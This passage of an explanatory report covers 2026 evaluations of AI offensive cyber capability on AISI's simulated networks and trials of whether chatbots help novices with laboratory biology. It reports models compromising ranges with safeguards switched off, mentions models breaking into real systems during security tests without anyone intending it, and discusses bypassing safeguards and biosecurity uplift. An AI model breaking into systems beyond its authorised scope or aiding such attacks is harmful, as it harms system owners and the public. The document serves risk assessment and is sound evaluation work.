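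### From puzzles to simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. It began by asking chatbots questions, then moved on to *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the model has to break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Before April 2025, no model could solve the expert-level challenges. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

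Puzzles make it easy to compare models, but each one tests a skill in isolation, while a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines. Small differences in reliability then add up. If every step succeeded independently with the same probability p, then:

chance of completing n steps = pⁿ

A model that succeeded at each step 73% of the time would complete 32 steps about once in 24,000 attempts. If it succeeded at each step 96% of the time, it would complete all 32 in 27% of attempts, and at 98% it would do so in 52%. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often try again, so this calculation is only a rough guide. But it explains how two models with similar puzzle scores can perform very differently over a whole attack.

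A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network on which people test attack and defence. AISI's range "The Last Ones" represents a small company with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes running the model in a standard software agent with access to existing security tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). So even a test of "one model" involves ordinary tools, much as the GTG-1002 campaign did.

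A range also gives partial credit, which shows how far a model got but not why it stopped. The model may have lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

### AISI's results from April to December 2026

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It averaged 22 of its 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But on the second-easiest level of puzzles, Mythos Preview did about as well as several other leading models, UC Today reported.

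A newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the success rate within weeks and completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial systems. By then the puzzles were too easy to tell the best models apart. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved the six longest puzzles on every attempt.

The ranges were also easy because they had no active defenders and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

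AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls, and AISI did not plant a way in. The models received only an objective. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised the range in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number of runs.

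| Model | Reported | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11, after a technical fault stopped a twelfth |
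| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes out of twelve leave little doubt that the model usually succeeds, but they do not prove that it always does, since a model with a true success rate of 80% would get the same result about 7% of the time.

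How the models worked may matter more than their score. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people had supplied the framework, and most of the tools were public.

The older GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure would have been hard to predict from tests of single skills. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared the same two OpenAI models on isolated tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, and Sol scored 94%. On finding and exploiting flaws, Astra scored 100% and Sol 85%. Someone who saw only these scores might have thought Astra was a modest improvement.

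### The conditions of the Zero Energy test

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Zorz lists several other conditions that made the task easier than a real attack:

- Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system responded to an intrusion.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well on the simulated machines.
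- A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, with access to protected services that they should have had to reach by way of other machines.
- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

The models might also have performed better with a bigger budget, better scaffolding or a human guide. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

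The lack of defenders is probably the most serious limitation. A 15-hour run would give a security team time to notice the attack, and Irregular's tests suggest that the newer models have not become much better at hiding. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. The setup error also leaves open whether the models could have got through the outer part of the network by themselves.

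Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened. The two testers evidently set different standards, and the difference has consequences, because the same word appears in OpenAI's definition of its "Critical" level of cyber risk. By that definition, as OpenAI sets it out, a model is Critical if it can do either of these things without human help:

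- find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them
- devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", and said before Astra's release that it could not rule out Critical. The first condition in OpenAI's threshold is about a famous technique, but the second is about the whole sequence, which is some evidence against the claim that assessments look only at one famous technique. Zero Energy comes close to testing the second condition directly, though the missing defenders and the setup error make it a weaker test than the definition seems to call for.

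The NCSC had no doubt that the result was important, and titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### The argument over Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected organisations, with up to $100 million in usage credits, to find and fix flaws in important software. Within two days, Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* argued that the advantage in AI security lies in "the system, not the model".

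Fort works at AISLE, a company that sells such a system. He describes finding and fixing flaws as a series of separate jobs: searching a large body of code for places worth examining, recognising what is wrong there, separating real flaws from false alarms and writing a repair. An attacker also has to build a working exploit. Fort thinks only some of these jobs need a leading model.

To test this, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had publicised, cut out the relevant code and showed it to eight small or cheap models. All eight recognised the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including a model that costs 11 cents per million tokens. Only one fully explained a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, and one that had done well on FreeBSD labelled the OpenBSD code robust. People who thought Anthropic was exaggerating often cited the comparison. According to *Are Mythos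 cyber capabilities overstated?*, Bruce Schneier, who had devised attack trees, also quoted it.

Critics objected mainly to the tests' use of isolated code. A commenter in the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared it to looking for a needle among two pieces of straw instead of in a haystack. Fort had acknowledged that the tests assumed a good system had already narrowed the search. But a stronger model might help most with that narrowing, so the tests cannot show that a cheap model would have found the flaws without it.

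False alarms were another problem. After a reader said that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort ran six models three times each on both the original and repaired versions. The models found the real flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code.

In a program with 10,000 functions, one of them flawed, a tool that wrongly flagged two-thirds of the others would raise more than 6,600 false alarms. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code may well be lower, since newly repaired code closely resembles the flawed version, and Fort thinks the wording of the prompt encouraged the models to find something. Fort reasonably took the result as support for the original argument, because the system around the model has to catch these mistakes. But nobody had shown that a system built on these small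 models could catch enough of them.

AISLE's own record is better evidence. Fort reports that AISLE has found more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 software projects since mid-2025, before Mythos Preview existed. AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and says the best one varied by task. The record shows that a good system can find many vulnerabilities without Mythos, but it doesn't show that the choice of model is unimportant.

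Both approaches were tried on curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Fort later wrote, in the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, that AISLE had since found six confirmed flaws in curl. That is a good result for the system, but it is hard to say how good without knowing how much effort each side put into the search.

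Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June and found clearer evidence that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at exploiting flaws than at finding them. On an index of about 15 tests, most of which measure exploit-building, it was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations rose in May to 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic's credits had paid for much extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

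The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a second comparison with publicly available models. Like Fort's, it did not rule out that Mythos Preview was better at building exploits, which attackers need but defenders can often do without when repairing a flaw.

AISI's ranges provide evidence that Fort's snippets could not. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported tests of GLM-5.2, then the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. (Anyone can download and run an open-weight model.) On the puzzles it matched closed models released four months earlier, but on the ranges it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it has fewer ranges than puzzles. Even so, the larger gap suggests that isolated tasks overstate what a less capable model can do.

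Zero Energy is stronger evidence for the same conclusion, since changing the model turned complete failure into complete success. That should not have happened if the surrounding system were nearly all that mattered. Fort is probably right that cheap models can do a large amount of routine searching, but the choice of model seems to be decisive when the target is difficult and nobody has narrowed the problem first.

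### How real breaches begin

AISI's ranges start when the attacker already has some access to the network. In a real breach, attackers often have to get that access first, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that they mostly do so by familiar means.

Guru and colleagues, who contributed some results to Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, found that the later stages of an attack, such as spreading through a network and taking data out, made up only 8.7% of the activity in their misuse data. The ranges therefore concentrate on the part of an attack for which criminals had used AI least. But the data end in March 2026, before Mythos Preview, and criminals' use of AI within networks was already growing.

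Over the summer of 2026, highly capable AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also broke into real systems during security tests, without anyone intending it. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most cases the models used basic means such as exposed login details.

Criminals do the same. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, and said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks, which they combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Richard Horne, the agency's head, had made a similar point three weeks earlier, blaming vulnerabilities that organisations have tolerated for too long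 and that attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

A cheaper model with a ready-made framework may be enough to breach an organisation with old, unpatched flaws, so whether a model can defeat Zero Energy hardly matters there. The new models make more difference to organisations that have done the basics well and have relied on few people being skilled enough to get past their defences.

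### What changes when one model does most of the work

Even with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, an attack is still a sequence. Someone has to choose the target, get a first foothold and make use of whatever the model obtains. By Schneier's rule for joint requirements, the costs add up:

cost of the attack = getting in + taking control + using the result

On a network like Zero Energy with nobody defending it, the middle term is now about $168 in usage costs. Reducing it to $50 would make little difference to most attackers. The first and last terms then account for nearly all of the cost, and they are where an attacker is most likely to need other tools and people.

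The low price also depends on having a model without working safeguards. An attacker has to steal one, bypass a public model's safeguards, or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. If the gap of four to seven months that AISI measured in July still holds, that open-weight model could appear in the first half of 2027. AISI warned that it could not predict from its July figures whether open models would match the most recent jumps.

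Until then, access to the leading model may be the main limit on attacks against well-protected targets. If so, it would make sense for an assessment to concentrate on that model, provided it tests the model on a whole network and not only on puzzles.

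## Trials of whether chatbots help novices with laboratory biology

A single model with standard hacking tools can carry out most of an attack on a simulated network because every step happens on a computer. Dangerous biology also requires physical work in a laboratory, and a chatbot by itself can only advise the person doing it. To measure how much a chatbot helps with that work, researchers therefore have to test people as well as models.

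### How an uplift trial works

In an *uplift trial*, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same tasks. One group can use AI models and the internet, while the other can use only the internet. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be similar on average, so a large difference in results is probably due to the models.

Researchers can report uplift in two ways:

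- difference = success rate with models − success rate without them
- ratio = success rate with models ÷ success rate without them

Rises from 1% to 3% and from 20% to 60% both triple the success rate, but the second adds 20 times as many successes. An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for a model. It has no internet-only group and shows only how well the model answers those questions.

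The question first came up after a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which chatbots suggested possible pandemic pathogens within an hour. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) summarises the controlled studies that followed. In 2024 the research institute RAND found no statistically significant difference in viability between attack plans made with a model and those made without one. OpenAI's study of 100 people, which Narayanan and Kapoor criticised, found at most a mild and non-significant gain in accuracy from GPT-4. Neither study required participants to do laboratory work.

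### The Active Site trial

The research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public trial with real laboratory work, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Most were undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods, but half came from biological fields.

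Participants had up to 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it or how to use the equipment. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and do the work themselves.

The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, textbooks and videos, and could read forums but not post on them. The 77 in the model group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of chatbot training before the researchers assigned them to groups.

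The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Hong and colleagues registered this measure before the trial began, and the assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

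Four people in the model group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks. The results for each task come from Active Site's own summary:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
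| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The P-value for the main result was 0.759, so if the models had made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would have occurred about three-quarters of the time.

The model group did better than the internet group on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where it also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates for growing cells just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model group and 63% of the internet group succeeded, a statistically significant difference. But leaving people out after randomisation can make the groups less comparable, and testing several tasks makes it more likely that one will show a significant difference by chance.

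Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of them, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the model group than in the comparison group. Active Site's summary gives this count as 16 of 17. Both counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because people must complete the earlier steps of a task to reach the later ones, so a group that leads early tends to stay ahead. A statistical analysis that accounted for progress within each task put the probability that the models had helped at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

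### What nine completions can rule out

There were only nine completions, and two more in the model group would have put it ahead. The model group's completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The main result is therefore compatible with models cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times what it would otherwise be.

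Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks to get more from the data. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is reasonable evidence against a very large average effect for these participants and models, but not against a modest one, which remains the best guess.

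The results still surprised most people who had tried to predict them. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

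The trial's results contradict the forecast that 27% of novices with chatbots would finish. But that forecast was 2.25 times the 12% predicted for novices without chatbots, and a ratio of 2.25 lies within the trial's confidence interval. Forecasters were clearly wrong about how hard the work was for novices, but the trial doesn't show whether they were wrong about how much a chatbot multiplies novices' chances of finishing.

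Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at another, only 2 to 3% of people would have both assembled the DNA and produced the virus. Instead, 5 to 7% did both and also grew the cells, so the successes were concentrated in a few capable people. An average effect across 153 volunteers is a poor guide to what a chatbot does for people like the nine who completed all three tasks, and they are presumably more relevant to the risk.

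### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found much more uplift on biology problems solved at a computer. The researchers gave 57 novices problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes without. For the longer coding and design problems, the researchers assigned each of the other 47, who had a technical background and could program, to work either with models or without them.

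Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is about three and a half times as high, and a far larger increase than any in the Active Site trial. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as 4.16 times more accurate, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer instead of the percentages.

On three of the four tests for which expert scores were available, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without models. Experts scored higher on the fourth test, which covered molecular biology, with 32.5% compared with 25.3% for novices with models. Experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have made the novices look better.

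The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices with access to them. Many participants checked or doubted the models' answers, and evidently some rejected correct ones.

The exception was a long virology design problem, on which novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which they think reduced the problem to interpreting a document. If so, much of the models' benefit on other tests may have come from finding the right information. This result is less reliable than the others, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help.

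The safeguards on these models seem to have made little difference. About 90% of the participants who had models did not indicate any difficulty with safeguards. Active Site's participants faced even less restriction, so refusals are unlikely to explain their weaker results.

### Hands-on skill and bad advice

Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift figures from such different studies, since a fourfold gain on written questions and a 1.4-fold gain at the laboratory bench measure different things. The usual explanation for the contrast is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. A novice may have perfect written instructions and still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that the cells look unhealthy.

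Some of what Active Site's participants reported fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Over the eight weeks, people in the model group came to think the models were helping them less, while people in the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) describes a pilot at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task with harmless bacteria. Three of the five who had ChatGPT succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in ChatGPT's favour about a quarter of the time.

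The pilot is more useful for what the researchers observed. While preparing it, they tried a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and sound, and it kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Someone who knows the machine would easily spot the mistake, but it confused the novices considerably.

A wrong instruction differs from a lack of manual skill because a better model could correct it. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the Active Site trial that tried to separate the two problems. They read the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set, which they could do entirely on a computer.

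Of the 60 people who requested materials, Rodriguez and colleagues counted 27 whose final attempt used a wrong combination and another four who chose an unsuitable method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials. The 12 successes were only 21% of that group, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle, but many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used them.

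Bad advice was therefore part of the bottleneck in the DNA task. The 41% probably overstates how well the others would have done with better advice, because people who worked out the right combination may also have been more careful in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed later anyway.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, goes further and calls inexperience a weak basis for security. It objects to using “tacit knowledge” for everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented. It estimates that a novice can learn basic manual techniques within weeks and a whole procedure within weeks or months, but needs years to develop the judgment to deal with new problems.

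The trial supports them on growing cells. Experts had expected this to be difficult without a teacher, but more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher or a chatbot. However, more than 80% of each group failed at each of the other two core tasks, despite eight weeks of access to a professional laboratory. Inexperience stopped most of these novices, though more might have succeeded with more time or better advice.

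### Whether newer models would do better

The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported that four new leading models came out during the trial. A null result from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about how much a chatbot can help a novice at the end of 2026, unless novices were held back by something that better models cannot fix.

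The reanalysis is the best reason to think a new trial would find more uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and that newer models handle badly written questions better. The second improvement could matter a great deal to novices, who often do not know what to ask.

The trial's numbers allow a rough estimate of how much this could change. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right ones, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the DNA task instead of 12 (16%). But only 18% of the model group succeeded at producing the virus, a task for which the researchers supplied ready-made DNA. Unless newer models also helped with that task, it would have limited the share who could complete all three to 18% at most.

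Tests of models alone suggest that their laboratory advice has improved but is still unreliable. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 149 changes that scientists had made to published laboratory procedures during real work, and asked nine models to make the same changes. The best model, Claude Opus 5, earned 59.2% of the available marks, and the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine problems with raw experimental data, and described improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra as well as areas where models still fall short. These tests cannot replace a new trial because they do not include novices.

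People may also get better at using the models. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault. But participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully, so encouraging novices to use chatbots more might not have helped.

Forecasters expected slow progress when Parry and colleagues surveyed them again after the trial. The median prediction was that 7% of a group using a model would finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. Those forecasts look low given the November reanalysis, which the forecasters had not seen, although their earlier forecasts were too high.

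Repeating the trial regularly would resolve more than debating the first one. The organiser writing for METR proposes a new round about twice a year, with several models in each. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but much of that money and time went into designing tasks and procedures that later trials could reuse. Companies would still have to make many release decisions between rounds, relying only on benchmarks and older trials.

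### Novices or experts

Even an up-to-date trial would not help much if it tested the wrong people. The usual argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them. In simplified form:

expected successful attacks = people in the group × share who would try × chance that each succeeds

Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would attempt an attack. On average, 100 million untrained people would include 100 potential attackers, while 100,000 trained biologists would include 0.1. The biologists would have to be a thousand times as likely to succeed to pose the same total risk, which is possible if novices have almost no chance without AI. But a chatbot that raised novices' chance even slightly could add more risk than one that made every biologist much more capable.

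People who would rather test experts reply that attackers are not a random sample of the population. For example, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had people with scientific training in its biological weapons programme. Someone with training may lack only one or two skills, and can ask a model precise questions and recognise a bad answer. They could benefit from a new model long before a complete novice does, so evaluators who wait for novices to succeed in trials could notice the danger too late.

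Some evidence suggests that trained people benefit more, but it comes from written work. In OpenAI's 2024 study, GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic reported a larger effect in a 2026 trial of biologists with doctorates. Those with a model averaged 0.64 out of 1 for their plans, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but assessors judged none of the plans fully viable.

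The Active Site trial found no sign that participants' biology experience changed how much models helped them grow cells. This is weak evidence against the experts' side, because the trial excluded anyone with substantial laboratory experience, so it compared only complete beginners with near-beginners.

Chan and colleagues want evaluators to report results separately for different kinds of users. In their view, a lone attacker gains mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while an organised group can make more use of the same information by pooling its skills and equipment. An insider at a laboratory may already have the materials and authorisation that others lack. State programmes are already capable, so they may gain little in relative terms, but a small improvement could have serious consequences when combined with their staff and facilities.

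Experts are much harder to test than novices. The difference in skill between a biologist with three years of experience and one with twenty may be larger than the difference a chatbot makes to either, so a small trial could easily end up with unequal groups. One solution is to have each expert do some tasks with a model and similar ones without it, as Zhang and colleagues did with their ten non-technical participants. Teams are even harder to test, because researchers must recruit whole groups and decide what counts as success on a new problem. The organiser writing for METR calls such trials essential and wants pilots to begin now.

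Testing people with some training seems better than testing novices, at least when the purpose is early warning. A company that finds that a chatbot doesn't help novices has learned little about whether it would help a graduate student who is stuck on one step. Novice trials are still useful as a baseline, and they are the right way to test the fear that chatbots will make expertise unnecessary.

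### What one person with a chatbot leaves out

The threat model behind the Active Site trial is a novice working alone with advice from a chatbot. The trial left out some difficulties that a real attempt would involve. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants who failed to assemble their own DNA could still attempt the virus task. Hong and colleagues caution that the results do not show that participants could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project independently. A real attacker would also have to do more than produce a virus, and the trial used a virus chosen for its safety.

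The trial also left out things that would make a real attempt easier. Participants could not ask a friend or post a question online, and they could work only during the sessions. They worked for hourly pay and a completion bonus, which would not motivate them in the same way as a determination to cause harm. They had general chatbots but no specialised biological models or laboratory robots, which can do parts of the work that a chatbot only describes. For such reasons, Hong and colleagues say their results are not a worst-case estimate.

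Leaving out other people may matter most. The trial counted a success only when one person completed all three core tasks, but a team needs just one member who can do each of them. If each member has a chance p of succeeding at a task and they work independently:

chance that at least one of n members succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the trial's success rates, a random team of five would have roughly a one-in-three chance of being able to do all three tasks between them, with or without chatbots, compared with about 6% for one person. This calculation leaves out the difficulty of coordinating a team and keeping it secret, but it suggests that adding four people could help more than a mid-2025 chatbot did.

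Forecasters also thought that laboratory skill was only one of several obstacles. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future laboratory trial in which 25% of the model group finished, compared with 5% of the internet group. Given that fivefold difference, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, only about doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

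## Biological research with several AI tools: reported cases

The Active Site trial tested beginners who had general chatbots but no specialised biological software. Trained scientists can use both. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that, in the company's view, could support the development of biological weapons. Unlike the trials, these cases come from real use, but they are much harder to interpret.

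### Language models and design tools

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) introduced the term *biological design tool* for a system that learns from biological data and helps design proteins or other biological agents. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns mainly from text and can explain a subject, plan work and help when an experiment goes wrong.

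In Sandbrink's view, language models mostly lower barriers, because they give more people access to what experts already know. Design tools mostly raise the ceiling, meaning the worst that a skilled group could do. That gives four possibilities:

| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Without design tools** | Few people can cause large-scale harm | More people have existing capabilities |
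| **With design tools** | Skilled groups have greater capabilities | More people have those greater capabilities |

The bottom right cell is the most worrying. Sandbrink expected language models to make design tools easier to use, and thought the models might eventually surpass the specialised tools at design. But Sandbrink also called the risks in the paper "largely speculative".

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a National Academies report by a committee of US experts, found that the design tools could design simple biological molecules, whose misuse would probably cause only local harm. The tools could also model a few specific features of existing pathogens, with serious limitations. No tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. These findings date from early 2025, and some are probably out of date.

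The committee's other main point was that AI helps most with ideas and designs, and that someone still has to make and test whatever it designs. That point has held up better. A biological design is harmless until someone produces it, unlike a deepfake, which can do harm as soon as the file exists.

Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that found 1,107 of these tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. A survey of 375 biological AI tools found safeguards against misuse in only 3% of them, or about 11.

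That figure sounds worse than it is, since many biological tools have no obvious dangerous use. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives a better idea of how many deserve attention. An earlier assessment of 57 leading tools rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning someone should examine them case by case. About half of the leading tools fell into neither group. But most of the Red tools were fully open source, so their developers cannot recall them or control who uses them.

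### When a language model operates the tools

The two categories have begun to merge. In January 2026, experts and congressional staff still discussed lower barriers and higher ceilings separately at a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026). But in a seminar published by ACHS (2026), Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe warned that fixed categories miss risks at the boundaries, and that safety rules written for language models do not suit design tools.

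An experiment with a beneficial purpose shows how far AI tools have merged. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude matched or outperformed leading human experts at designing small proteins that attach to chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) puts the number of targets at 14. The models worked autonomously, with internet access, links to other software and a large amount of computing power. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside companies had to make and test the proteins, a stage that still takes weeks.

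There is less public evidence on dangerous uses. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents and found that they could manage initial interactions with biological tools. That could reduce the expertise a user needs, but getting a useful design from a program is much harder than starting it. The researchers recommended testing the agents' design ability separately.

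The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) argues that an agent and a biological tool may together have capabilities that testing either alone would not reveal. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt raised the same concern about combinations of safe models. The Forum recommends that developers test agents and tools in combination, and considers safeguards inside individual tools unlikely to be enough. The brief is preliminary and based on conversations with experts, and most of its claims are about what "may" happen. Still, the leading AI companies' own industry body wrote it, so it is hard to argue that those companies have overlooked the problem.

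Several other assessments from 2026 also cover more than single models. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) arranges possible safeguards by the steps someone would take to create a threat. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, recommends treating AI models, design tools and automated laboratories as one interacting system. The claim that assessments focus on one famous technique is therefore too broad for biology. It fits the published tests better than the policy papers, because most of the tests still concern a language model, with or without a human user.

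### The five cases

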